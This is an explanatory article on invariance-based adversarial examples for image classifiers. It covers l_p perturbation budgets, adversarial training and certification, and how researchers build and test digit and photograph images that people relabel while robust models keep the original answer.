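# Invariance-based attacks on adversarially trained networks, and why l_p-bounded training makes models too smooth

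## What is an invariance-based adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the familiar kind, an attacker alters a picture so slightly that people see the same thing as before, but the model changes its answer. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the alteration changes what people see, but the model still gives the answer that was right for the original picture.

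In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. To a person the result is a 5, but a model made robust to small changes still classifies it as a 3.

Adversarial training, the usual way to harden a model, is the suspected cause of this error. It trains the model to give one answer everywhere within a fixed distance of each training image, on the assumption that no change that small alters the correct answer. In this example, such a change did alter it. One such image shows that the human label can change close to the original, and that some model failed to change its answer accordingly. Showing that adversarial training caused the failure takes separate evidence, because ordinary networks also make mistakes on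 odd-looking digits.

### Images, distances and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed list of classes. For a grey image, x is a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network scores every class and returns the one with the highest score. Three datasets recur in this literature: MNIST, with 28 by 28 pixel images of the ten digits; CIFAR-10, with small colour photographs in ten classes; and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST is by far the easiest. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because in 2020 it was the only vision task on which anyone had made models robust to more than negligible changes.

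To speak of a "small" change, researchers subtract the original image from the altered one and measure the resulting list of numbers with an l_p norm. Suppose an image has only three pixels and the change is (0.3, 0, −0.1):

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, 0, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | number of pixels that change | 2 |
| l_1 | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| l_2 | ordinary (Euclidean) length | √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.32 |
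| l_infinity | largest change to any one pixel | 0.3 |

(Strictly speaking l_0 is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double its l_0 size, but the literature treats it as one.)

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make under the chosen norm. The l_p ball around x contains all the images within that distance of x. It is round only for l_2. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, their survey of provable defences, that with two pixels the l_1 region is a diamond and the l_infinity region is a square.

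The choice of norm matters as much as the budget. If 20 pixels of an MNIST image flip from black to white, the change has l_0 size 20, l_2 size about 4.5 and l_infinity size 1, the largest possible. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the l_infinity size is 0.3, but the l_2 size is 8.4 and the l_0 size is 784. An image can therefore lie well inside the ball for one norm and far outside the ball for another, so calling a model robust means little without specifying the norm and the budget.

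### Adversarial training, PGD and certification

Undefended networks do very badly under attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an ordinary MNIST network to 99.2% accuracy on test digits. After a simple one-step attack with an l_infinity budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 6.4%. Their remedy was to put the attacker inside the training problem:

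$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, (x, y) for an image and its label drawn from the data D, δ for the change to the image, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from label y. In the inner maximum, an attacker looks for the change to each image, within the budget, that increases the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss under those worst-case changes low on average over the data.

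Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The search starts from a random point in the ball. At each step it computes, for every pixel, whether lightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and moves the pixel by a small amount α in that direction. The operation Π then moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to within that limit. On MNIST, the search used 40 steps with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it used 7 steps with α = 2 and ε = 8, on a scale where pixel values run to 255. Training then proceeds as usual, but on the worst image found instead of the original.

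In these formulas, y is the label of the unaltered image, and it stays the same for every δ, whatever x + δ looks like. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity", and they named better measures of it as an important direction for later work. They also knew that the budget has an upper limit, and remarked that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

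The standard score for the result is robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the model still gives the original label under attack. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried at the training budget, their MNIST network scored 89.3% (98.8% with no attack) and their CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% (87.3% with no attack). These figures are upper limits, because PGD may miss a damaging change that exists within the ball.

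Certified robustness closes that gap with a mathematical proof that the model's answer cannot change anywhere within the budget around a given input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, build on a method that replaces each pixel value with an interval extending ε in both directions. The method carries these intervals through the network layer by layer, keeping them wide enough to contain every possible value. The proof succeeds if the correct class outscores every other class even in the worst case. When the bounds are too loose, it fails even for images on which no attack would succeed, so certified accuracy errs on the low side. Zhang and colleagues train on these worst-case bounds, tightened by a second technique, and report a verified error of 12.06% on MNIST at an l_infinity budget of 0.4. For nearly 88%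 of test digits, the model therefore keeps the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel.

The certificate guarantees that the model assigns the original label to every image in the ball around a certified digit. If people would label one of those images differently, the certificate also proves that the model gets that image wrong.

### The two definitions

To say this precisely, one needs a way to refer to the correct answer for any image at all, including images that no dataset contains. Tramèr and colleagues use a labelling oracle, O, a function that returns the class people would assign to an input, or a "garbage" class, ⊥, when people would assign none. Random static belongs in the garbage class, and so does the uniform grey square. For images in the dataset, they take the oracle and the dataset to agree. With x′ for the altered image, the two definitions look like this:

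| | Sensitivity-based adversarial example | Invariance-based adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | the model is right: f(x) = O(x) = y | the model is right: f(x) = O(x) = y |
| Size of the change | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Model's answer | changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x) | stays: f(x′) = f(x) |
| Human label | assumed to stay: O(x′) = O(x) | changes to another valid class: O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥ |

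Some papers call sensitivity-based adversarial examples "perturbation-based". The garbage class rules out invariance-based examples made by simply erasing the digit. A classifier has to return one of its classes, so it would have no right answer to give for an erased digit.

The word "assumed" in the last row matters because Tramèr and colleagues' formal definition of a sensitivity-based example restricts the model's answer and the size of the change, but not the human label of x′. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also requires the altered image to belong to the same class as the original according to a "ground truth" classifier, which stands for human judgement and has an extra label for nonsensical inputs. Under the textbook's definition, an image that people would label differently after the change can never count as a sensitivity-based example. It can under Tramèr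 and colleagues' definition, which matches robust accuracy because the people who run such tests do not ask anyone to relabel the attacked images.

Suppose that the smallest change that makes people read a certain 3 as another digit takes 20 pixels. With a budget of 10 pixels, every image in the ball is still a 3 to a person, or at worst illegible, so no invariance-based example exists. With a budget of 25, the ball contains an image that people call a 5. If the model classifies that image as a 3, it has missed a real change, and the image is an invariance-based example. If the model classifies it as a 5, it matches the human label, but its output has changed within the budget, so the image meets the formal conditions for a sensitivity-based example and counts as an error in robust accuracy. The two definitions describe separate failures only if every change within the budget preserves the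 human label, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that some well-known robust models use budgets for which this is false.

In experiments, the oracle is a group of people. Tramèr and colleagues showed images to 40 evaluators and counted a label as changed when at least 70% agreed on the same new one. All the evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. But they reached no consensus on 18 of the 100 images made by changing a limited number of pixels. An oracle that gives every image a single correct label is therefore an idealisation, and it is weakest near the border between two digits, where these attacks operate.

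### Why the change has a limit

The idea is older than the bounded definition. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), presented at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), introduced the term for networks with no special defence and attributed much of the problem to the standard training loss. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), written for a safety workshop at the same conference, studied models built to resist small changes and argued that such robustness can make the problem worse. The paper that opened this section, from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, is by the same five authors, with Tramèr named first.

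Neither of the earlier definitions limits the size of the change. The altered image only has to produce the same output as the original while having a different human label. In the 2018 paper, "output" could mean the values at some layer inside the network or the full list of class scores, and the condition is then hard to meet because so many numbers have to match. If "output" means only the final answer, the condition is very easy to meet. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network gets 1.2% of ordinary test digits wrong. One of these ordinary mistakes might be a 3 that the network classifies as an 8. Without a size limit, this 3 would count as an invariance-based example for every 8 the network classifies correctly, because it gets the same answer and has a different human label. Tramèr and colleagues call this a "trivial" attack and added the size limit to exclude it.

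The bound also helps determine which failure an image represents. Jacobsen and colleagues showed in their 2018 paper that without a bound, the same image can illustrate either failure, depending on the starting point. If a model calls a 5 a 3, its answer has changed from the one it gives for a clean 5 that it gets right, while the human label has stayed the same. But compared with a clean 3 that the model gets right, only the human label has changed. With a bound of ε, only originals within ε of the image count as starting points. The altered digit in the opening example is 20 pixels from a real 3.

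### What "over-smooth" means

A model is over-smooth, or excessively invariant, when its answer stays constant across a region in which the human label changes. In the workshop paper, Jacobsen and colleagues describe the aim of the defences as uniform continuity, meaning that inputs within ε of each other must produce nearly the same output. Taken to its limit, this aim produces a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Such a classifier is useless, even though no change to the input alters its answer and it therefore has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples.

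The constant classifier is a toy example in the workshop paper, but Mądry and colleagues had already observed it in practice. When they trained small-capacity networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input, although they could learn to classify accurately under ordinary training.

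## Why does no l_p distance match what people see as the same image?

Adversarial training gives every image in the l_p ball the label of the image at its centre. This is safe only if a small change in pixel values is also a small change in what the picture shows, and that can fail even on MNIST. If every pixel of a black-and-white digit moves 0.3 towards grey, so that black becomes 0.3 and white becomes 0.7, the digit looks washed out but is still readable. This change has an l_2 size of 8.4, while the 20-pixel change with which Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 has an l_2 size of at most about 4.5. The 5 is therefore closer to the original 3 in l_2 distance than a faded copy of the same 3 would be.

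Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, made a similar comparison with real digits. For each norm, he looked for the closest pair of MNIST images with different labels, excluding 1s because many look like 7s. He then added random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel to a 4, which remained easy to read, and measured the size of the noise.

| Norm | Closest pair with different labels | Distance between the two | Size of the harmless noise |
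|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | a 3 and a 7 | 63 | 784 |
| l_1 | a 7 and a 9 | 19.9 | 116 |
| l_2 | a 4 and a 9 | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| l_infinity | a 4 and a 9 | 0.76 | 0.3 |

The noise is smaller than the change to another digit only under l_infinity. Goodfellow explains that limiting the change to each pixel stops an attacker from putting the whole change into a few pixels, and so from fully erasing a stroke or drawing a new one. He recommends l_infinity for this kind of task and warns mainly against l_2, because l_0 and l_1 can do better in other examples.

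The l_infinity distance also fails to match what people see. A single white speck in the corner of a digit has l_infinity size 1, the largest possible, yet nobody would relabel the digit because of it. The pixel-by-pixel average of the 4 and the 9 in the last row lies only 0.38 from each of them. If people read the average as a digit, it differs from at least one of the two originals, so changing that original by at most 0.38 per pixel is enough to change its human label. This is within the budget of 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues used for their certified model.

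### What the norms leave out

An l_p norm depends only on the sizes of the pixel changes, not on where the pixels are or whether they get lighter or darker. Suppose that, instead of turning the 3 into a 5, someone brightens 20 scattered background pixels by the same 20 amounts. People still see a 3 with some specks on it, because they go by where the ink is. But its distance from the original is exactly the same as the 5's in every l_p norm, including l_0 and l_infinity.

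The l_p distance can also be large between images that look nearly the same to people. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any l_p metric, because nearly every pixel takes on its neighbour's value. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives figures for two small colour photographs, a dog and a horse, that still look much the same to a person after other researchers slightly rotated and shifted them. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, the l_2 distance was at least 15.83, and the l_infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

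Raising the distance limit ε doesn't make l_p distance match what people see as the same image, because it allows more drastic changes along with more harmless ones. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the images at exactly distance ε from a photograph include some that look obviously different and others that a viewer takes a long time to tell apart from it.

### Photographs

In larger photographs, the object that decides the label may occupy only a small part of the frame, which makes the mismatch easy to produce. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an l_2 distance of 19, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry, at a distance of 22. Random noise of the same l_2 size is imperceptible when spread over the whole picture. Many ImageNet networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers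 in total. At that size, an l_2 change of 19 spread evenly moves each number by only 0.05, but the same change can move every colour value by 0.3 if it is confined to a patch of about 37 by 37 pixels.

The earlier workshop paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives an example in which an obvious change has a smaller l_2 distance than a nearly imperceptible one. Replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry measures 23.2, while a nearly imperceptible change to the same photograph measures 24.3. They concede that this example is ambiguous because the photograph contains two objects. A model that keeps its answer for all changes up to 24.3 must still answer "tennis ball" after the strawberry has replaced the ball.

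Tramèr and colleagues also give an l_infinity example, though the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from a 2018 paper by Co, de Maupeou and colleagues. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* attacked image classifiers with procedural noise, the computer-generated patterns used in film and graphics to create natural-looking textures. A classifier labelled a photograph of a tabby cat "shower curtain" after one such pattern was laid over it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a change of 16/255 per colour value can be enough to make a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Tabby cat and shower curtain are both ImageNet classes, and random noise of the same size has no meaning to a viewer.

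Co and colleagues, however, present the same picture as an ordinary misclassification of a cat. The classifier's confidence was low, with a probability of 0.236 for shower curtain and 0.157 for tabby. Neither paper reports asking people what they saw. The example shows that a patterned change looks very different from random noise of equal l_infinity size, but not whether anyone would stop calling the picture a cat.

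### Asking people

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three online studies, one each for l_0, l_2 and l_infinity, and asked them to choose the best of ten labels for each of 25 images. The l_0 study used 75 MNIST digits and split 201 of the participants into three groups. The first group saw the unaltered digits. The second saw versions that a standard attack had altered to fool Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, with no attempt to mislead people. The third saw versions that a member of the team had redrawn by hand, changing as few pixels as possible, until both a person and the network would get them wrong.

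The attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average and the hand edits changed 4.5%, or about 35 pixels. Participants chose the original label 95% of the time for the unaltered digits, 97% for the attacked digits and 3% for the hand-edited digits. The two kinds of change were nearly equal in l_0 size, but only the hand edits changed the label most people chose. The studies with l_2 and l_infinity, which used CIFAR-10 photographs, also found that participants were less accurate when the changes were designed to mislead people.

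The ten labels did not include "none of these", so a wrong answer could mean that the participant saw another digit or couldn't read the image. Illegibility probably explains few of the wrong answers on the redrawn digits, because the participants who saw them rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5 on average, against 4.47 for the unaltered digits. The redrawn digits show that the human label can change within a small l_0 distance, but they aren't evidence that a robust model fails to follow such a change, because they also fooled the network.

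From this and the earlier work on rotated images, Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small l_p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. They already suggested that adversarial training might therefore teach a network to classify images differently from people. They also allow that changes within a lower budget than theirs might never mislead a person, though ordinary attacks might then work less well.

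Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, would accept much of this criticism, but he holds that the norm ball was never meant to model human perception. It lets researchers copy the label from a nearby labelled image, because asking people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. He thinks the budget should be as large as possible without changing the class, whether or not people can see the change. On this view, an l_p norm can be useful even if it measures similarity poorly, provided that the budget preserves the label.

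### Misalignment and the label-changing distance

Tramèr and colleagues turn the mismatch into a definition. A distance is aligned with the labelling oracle O if

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2)\quad\text{whenever}\quad O(x)=O(x_1)=y\ \text{ and }\ O(x_2)\neq y.$$

A distance is aligned with what people see only if, from any starting image, every image of the same class is closer than every image outside that class. One exception makes the distance misaligned. The 3 with specks and the 5 are equally far from the original 3 in every l_p norm, so this one example rules out all of them.

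The second definition concerns a single image x with label y. Its label-changing distance is the size of the smallest change Δ that makes people assign another valid class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\,\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\,\}$$

Changes that only make the image illegible (⊥) don't count. Nobody can compute ε*(x), because O stands for people. Each altered image that people relabel gives an upper limit on ε*(x). For the 3 that became a 5, that limit is 20 pixels in l_0. A lower limit would require knowing that no smaller change would make people relabel the image. Researchers can therefore use an example to show that a budget is too large for some image, but not that it is small enough.

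Using these two definitions, Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of budget prevents both kinds of adversarial example. If the budget is below ε*(x), all the legible images in the ball have the label y, so robustness there is desirable. But because the distance is misaligned, other images with label y lie outside the ball, further away than ε*(x). The faded 3, at an l_2 distance of 8.4, is one of them. Robustness inside the ball doesn't determine how the model classifies such images, so a change that preserves the label may still fool it.

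Now raise the budget above ε*(x), perhaps to 8.4 so as to cover the faded 3. The ball now contains the 5, at a distance of no more than 4.5. If the model is right about x and gives the same answer throughout the ball, it calls the 5 a 3, and the 5 is an invariance-based adversarial example. (Tramèr and colleagues count a budget exactly equal to ε*(x) among the smaller ones. Under their own definitions the nearest image of another class is already in the ball at that point, so the safe range stops just short of it.)

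This argument is stronger for the larger budget. If a model gives the same answer everywhere within that budget of x, and the region contains images with two different human labels, the model must be wrong on some of them, even without misalignment. A certificate guarantees that the model is constant around a certified image, while high robust accuracy under PGD only makes this likely for most images.

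For the smaller budget, the argument shows only that the model might misclassify the faded 3. The model might equally well get it right, since nothing in the argument forces a mistake outside the ball. If it does err, an ordinary network might have made the same mistake, in which case adversarial training has failed to remove a weakness rather than created one. So neither half of the argument shows that training with a budget below ε*(x) is harmful. Only experiments can show whether such training makes a model miss real changes further out.

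The argument also concerns one image at a time, while adversarial training normally uses a single radius for the whole dataset. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others, and warned that one radius might not suit all the data. A radius can be safe for most images but too large for the rest. Sharif and colleagues suggested a separate radius for each image, but unless these can be set automatically, people would have to judge every image.

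### Is an aligned distance possible?

An aligned distance would remove the dilemma, because the ball of images closer to x than ε*(x) would contain all of x's class and nothing from any other valid class. Tramèr and colleagues prove (Lemma 4) that finding such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

Suppose first that we have an aligned distance for digits. We can then build a perfect classifier from ten stored images, one of each digit, by giving each new image the label of the nearest stored one. If the new image is a 7, the stored 7 must be the nearest by definition, because it is the only stored image with the same label. The same reasoning applies to every legible image, however odd.

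For the other direction, suppose f is a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Because f is perfect, images of the same class are at distance 0 and images of different classes are at distance 1, which is all that alignment requires. This distance is odd because two quite different 3s are at distance 0, but the definition allows any function of two images.

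Tramèr and colleagues infer that in general there is no hope of having such a distance. That seems right for exact alignment, which is a strict requirement. It fails if, among all possible images, even one sprawling 3 is further from a neat 3 than some 8 is. Even a perfect measure of how similar pictures look to people would probably fail it, because the definition concerns only class membership, and images from different classes can look more alike than images from the same class. For example, a white cat on a sofa looks more like a white dog on the same sofa than like a black cat up a tree.

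Adversarial training needs only a region around each training image in which the human label stays the same, preferably a large one. A sufficiently small l_p ball is such a region, and Lemma 4 does not rule out a distance that gives a larger one.

The proof also covers imperfect distances. If a distance gets a few comparisons wrong, the ten-image classifier can misclassify only the new images involved in those comparisons, so a fairly good distance gives a fairly good classifier. Conversely, an MNIST network with 99% accuracy already gives a distance that is nearly aligned on ordinary digits. But the distance has to be right for images that an attacker has altered, and the network may misclassify those.

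### Distances built to match human perception

Image-processing researchers designed an older measure, SSIM (structural similarity), to improve on pixel-by-pixel comparison. It compares the structure of two images and gives 1 for identical ones. Sharif and colleagues found that it can score images that look alike low and images that look different high. It gave only 0.36 for the horse photograph and its slightly moved copy, but 0.95 for a portrait and a version with another person's face swapped in. The original portrait and a copy with random noise added scored lower, at 0.87.

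Newer measures such as LPIPS and DreamSim are trained on human judgements of similarity, and some of the old faults have largely gone. *MS-GS* (2025), a paper on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, compared images with copies shifted by a few pixels. SSIM and PSNR, a standard score computed from the squared pixel differences, both dropped steeply. DreamSim stayed almost flat, but it fell steadily when the researchers added blur. This is progress on the problem of one-pixel shifts that Gilmer and colleagues raised.

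Measures such as LPIPS still don't fully agree with people. *CLPIPS* (2026), which retrains LPIPS on people's rankings of AI-generated images, reports that these measures fall short of judgements tied to a particular task or user. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to scoring similarity with a single number, since two pictures can be alike in one respect and unlike in another. Using a million human judgements on 25,000 sets of three images, it also finds that even the strongest models that handle both images and text often disagree with people about similarity in a specified aspect.

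A distance can score well on the usual tests without reliably tracking an image's class, which is what matters for adversarial training. One widely used collection, BAPPS, contains about 484,000 human judgements. As *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes it, people see a small reference patch with two distorted versions and choose the one that looks closer, or they decide whether a patch and its distorted version look the same. They don't have to name what a patch shows. A distance could agree with all of these answers and still put a 3 and a 5 close together, because the two digits look alike. Anyone who trained a model with a DreamSim budget instead of an l_p budget would still have to ask people whether all images within that budget keep the same label.

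## How is an image changed so that people relabel it within the budget?

Ideally, an attacker would find the image at the label-changing distance ε*(x), but nobody can compute that distance. Tramèr and colleagues instead search MNIST's tens of thousands of labeled digits for one that nearly matches the source image but belongs to another class, then move the source image towards it. The difference between the two digits is a small change that may alter the label.

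### Lining up a digit of another class

Suppose the source image is an 8. The attack copies training images that are not 8s, then rotates the copies by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shears (slants) them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. It then picks the copy closest to the source, which is a 3 in the example that Tramèr and colleagues illustrate.

The transformations are there because l_p distance is sensitive to small shifts. Without them, the search would miss a 3 that needs to be only slightly wider or further left to line up with the 8.

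The method assumes that people still read a transformed 3 as a 3. In the 2019 workshop version of this work, Jacobsen and colleagues claimed only that such transformations are less likely than l_p changes to alter a digit's label. In both versions, the researchers checked the assumption with people and dropped any candidate that violated it. The attack succeeded more often when they first removed the least typical 20% of training images, presumably because people are less likely to read an image as a 3 if it is based on an oddly written 3.

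### Changing as few pixels as possible

Copying the whole aligned 3 over the 8 would change the label, but also many pixels that don't affect how a person reads the digit. The l_0 version of the attack is designed to leave those pixels unchanged.

The attack first keeps only the pixels where the two images differ by more than 1/2. MNIST strokes have grey edges, and l_0 counts a change from 0.8 to 0.9 the same as a change from black to white. Ignoring the slight differences therefore reduces the l_0 distance a lot and barely affects how the digit looks.

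The attack then groups the remaining pixels using spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing points into connected clusters. The 8 and the 3 in the example differ in three clusters, and only one is needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Since the attack can apply or omit each cluster, there are 2³ = 8 candidate images. Tramèr and colleagues show three of them. One still doesn't look like a 3, one is a 3 with unnecessary pixels at the bottom, and one is a 3 with only the necessary change.

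To avoid asking a person about every candidate, the attack scores each one with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images. This GAN produces digits of a requested class, and the score measures how likely the candidate is as an example of that class. Choosing candidates by this score halves the number of changed pixels on average.

The successful images differ from their sources in 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the image, with a median of 25. The l_0 attack has no fixed budget and returns the smallest change it finds. About half of the successful images are within 25 pixels of their sources, the budget Tramèr and colleagues used when they tested the same models against ordinary l_0 attacks.

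### Fading one digit into another

Under l_infinity there is no need to choose which pixels to change, because the budget applies to each pixel separately and changing another one costs nothing extra. The attack picks an aligned target image x* and moves every pixel of the source x towards it as far as the budget allows:

$$x'_i = x_i + \mathrm{clip}(x^*_i - x_i,\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon)$$

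Here i runs over the pixels, and "clip" limits the change to each pixel to at most ε. Tramèr and colleagues got more convincing results when they fixed the target class in advance than when they took the nearest image of any other class. For example, they always moved a 1 towards a 7 or a 4.

With white strokes (1) on a black background (0), each pixel falls into one of four cases:

| Source pixel | Target pixel | Result at ε = 0.3 | Result at ε = 0.4 | Result at ε = 0.5 |
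|---|---|---|---|---|
| stroke | stroke | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stroke | background | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| background | stroke | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| background | background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher budget changes more labels because it lets old strokes fade further and new ones become brighter. At a budget of 0.3, a stroke that should disappear fades only to 0.7 and a new stroke reaches only 0.3, so the old stroke is still more than twice as bright. At 0.4, the two reach 0.6 and 0.4, which halves the gap. At 0.5, they are equally bright, so pixel brightness no longer makes the old digit more visible than the new one.

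With a budget below 0.5, a full-brightness stroke from the source digit always stays brighter than an added stroke, yet people do sometimes relabel the image. The strokes that both digits share keep their full brightness, and the viewer has to interpret the dimmer ones. The best candidates for relabeling are probably pairs of images that line up so well that they differ only in a short or faint stroke. For instance, a budget of 0.3 can black out any source pixel with a brightness of 0.3 or less.

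### One set of images for every model

Unlike PGD, the MNIST attack doesn't use the classifiers being tested. Tramèr and colleagues chose this design because human labels are expensive. They could pay for one set of labelled images and test every classifier on it, whereas an attack tailored to each model would need new labels each time.

In their experiments, an attack therefore succeeds when people change their label, whatever any classifier does. They measure separately whether a classifier keeps its old answer, and the robust classifiers agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. All the classifiers see the same images, so none does worse merely because the attack was tuned to it. But the search doesn't target the images on which a particular model is weakest. This matters less for a certified model, because it is certain to misclassify any relabelled image within the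 budget around a certified digit.

Even without a classifier, the attack takes minutes per image, mostly to line up the digits. Of MNIST's 60,000 training images, about 54,000 belong to other classes than the source, and about 43,000 remain after the least typical fifth is removed. Shifts of up to 6 whole pixels in each direction allow 13 × 13 = 169 positions, which makes over 7 million comparisons for one source image before any rotation, shearing or resizing. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to speed up the search but expected that someone could. The human labelling is harder to speed up. Jacobsen and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each norm but used only 100 for each in their human study.

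### Images made by hand and the human study

Tramèr and colleagues also made images by hand, using an editor they built that lets a person change individual pixels but enforces the l_p budget. One of them altered each of 50 random test digits until, in that person's view, it belonged to another class. A person editing by hand doesn't have to follow a single target image and can judge the result by eye.

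Each of the 40 people in the study classified 100 digits. Half were unaltered, and the rest were a random selection of altered ones. By the 70% rule, the success rates were:

| Type of change | Made by the algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | 55% | not reported |
| l_infinity, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l_infinity, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Two of these figures are uncertain. The 2019 version gives 55% and 21% in its table, but its text says people agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 l_0 images and 14 of the 100 l_infinity images. The 2020 text reports 55 l_0 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus. These add up to 107, but would add up to 100 if the first number were 48.

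The authors may have used two rules. When they tested the classifiers, they may have sorted the images by the most common human answer, even if fewer than 70% of people gave it. That rule would count some of the undecided images as successes, and seven extra successes in each group would produce the figures in the table. Neither version states that they did this. If they did, the success rates under the 70% rule are 48% and 14%.

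Only a few people also judged each image. If the 40 people covered all the images in one study, they made 2,000 judgements of altered digits. The algorithm produced 300 of these digits and people made at least 50 by hand, so each digit received fewer than six judgements on average. With five judgements, 70% agreement requires four people, so one person's answer can decide whether the image counts as a success.

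The result at 0.4 doesn't depend on such details. People relabelled 88% of the hand-made images but only 37% of the algorithm's, so the ball around a digit often contains an image with a different human label that the algorithm fails to find. The algorithm's success rate is therefore a lower limit on how many digits have such an image within the budget. At 0.3, a person editing by hand changed the label of only about a quarter of the digits. That fits the arithmetic above, although one person's failure to find a change doesn't prove that none exists.

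The failures also mean that the algorithm's labels for its own images can't be trusted. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), which trains networks on such images, had ten people relabel 500 of them for comparison.

### Using the gradients of a robust model

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the digit attack works only where it makes sense to compare images pixel by pixel. Photographs of different things rarely line up. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) report a typical l_2 distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Blending photographs with random ones from another class, within an l_2 budget of 30, didn't make people more likely to report that class.

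For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues suggest using the gradients of a robust model. They cite Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, who used a model robust to very small l_infinity changes to turn CIFAR-10 images into something between two classes, with changes of 32/255 per colour value. The procedure is PGD, except that each step lowers the loss for a chosen new class instead of raising the loss for the old one.

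The result depends on the model that supplies the gradients. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) reports that with an ordinary network, the search quickly reaches very high confidence in the new class but adds only fine-grained noise to the image. With an l_2-robust network, features of the new class appear. This is plausibly because adversarial training has made the network insensitive to the noise that would otherwise be the easiest way to change its answer, so the search has to make changes that resemble the new class.

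Gaziv and colleagues tested this method on 119 people. They trained a network at an l_2 budget of 3 and used its gradients to alter photographs by an l_2 distance of up to 30. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories. At a budget of 30, about 90% of the answers did not match the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers.

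The 60% figure is stronger evidence of relabelling than the 90% figure. Participants had to pick one of the nine categories, so the 90% may include people who could no longer tell what the picture showed. Both figures are averages over many images, some judged by only two people, and can't be compared directly with success rates under the 70% rule.

This method is also much faster. Gaziv and colleagues produced 100 images in under five minutes on one graphics processor. Training the robust network took about eight days on four processors, but the network only has to be trained once.

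Unlike the MNIST attack, this one uses a classifier to guide the search and works by changing the label that classifier assigns, so the images are not invariance-based examples for that classifier. People typically needed a change about twice as large as a similar robust network did before they were equally likely to stop choosing the original category. The images could still be useful for testing a different model, trained with a larger budget, which may keep assigning the original label after people have changed theirs.

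### Editing with generative models

Research on explaining classifiers has produced another set of tools. A visual counterfactual explanation shows a user how an image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, start from this standard definition, in which x₀ is the original, y₀ its class and d a distance:

$$x_1 = \arg\min_{x'} d(x', x_0)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x') = y_1 \neq y_0$$

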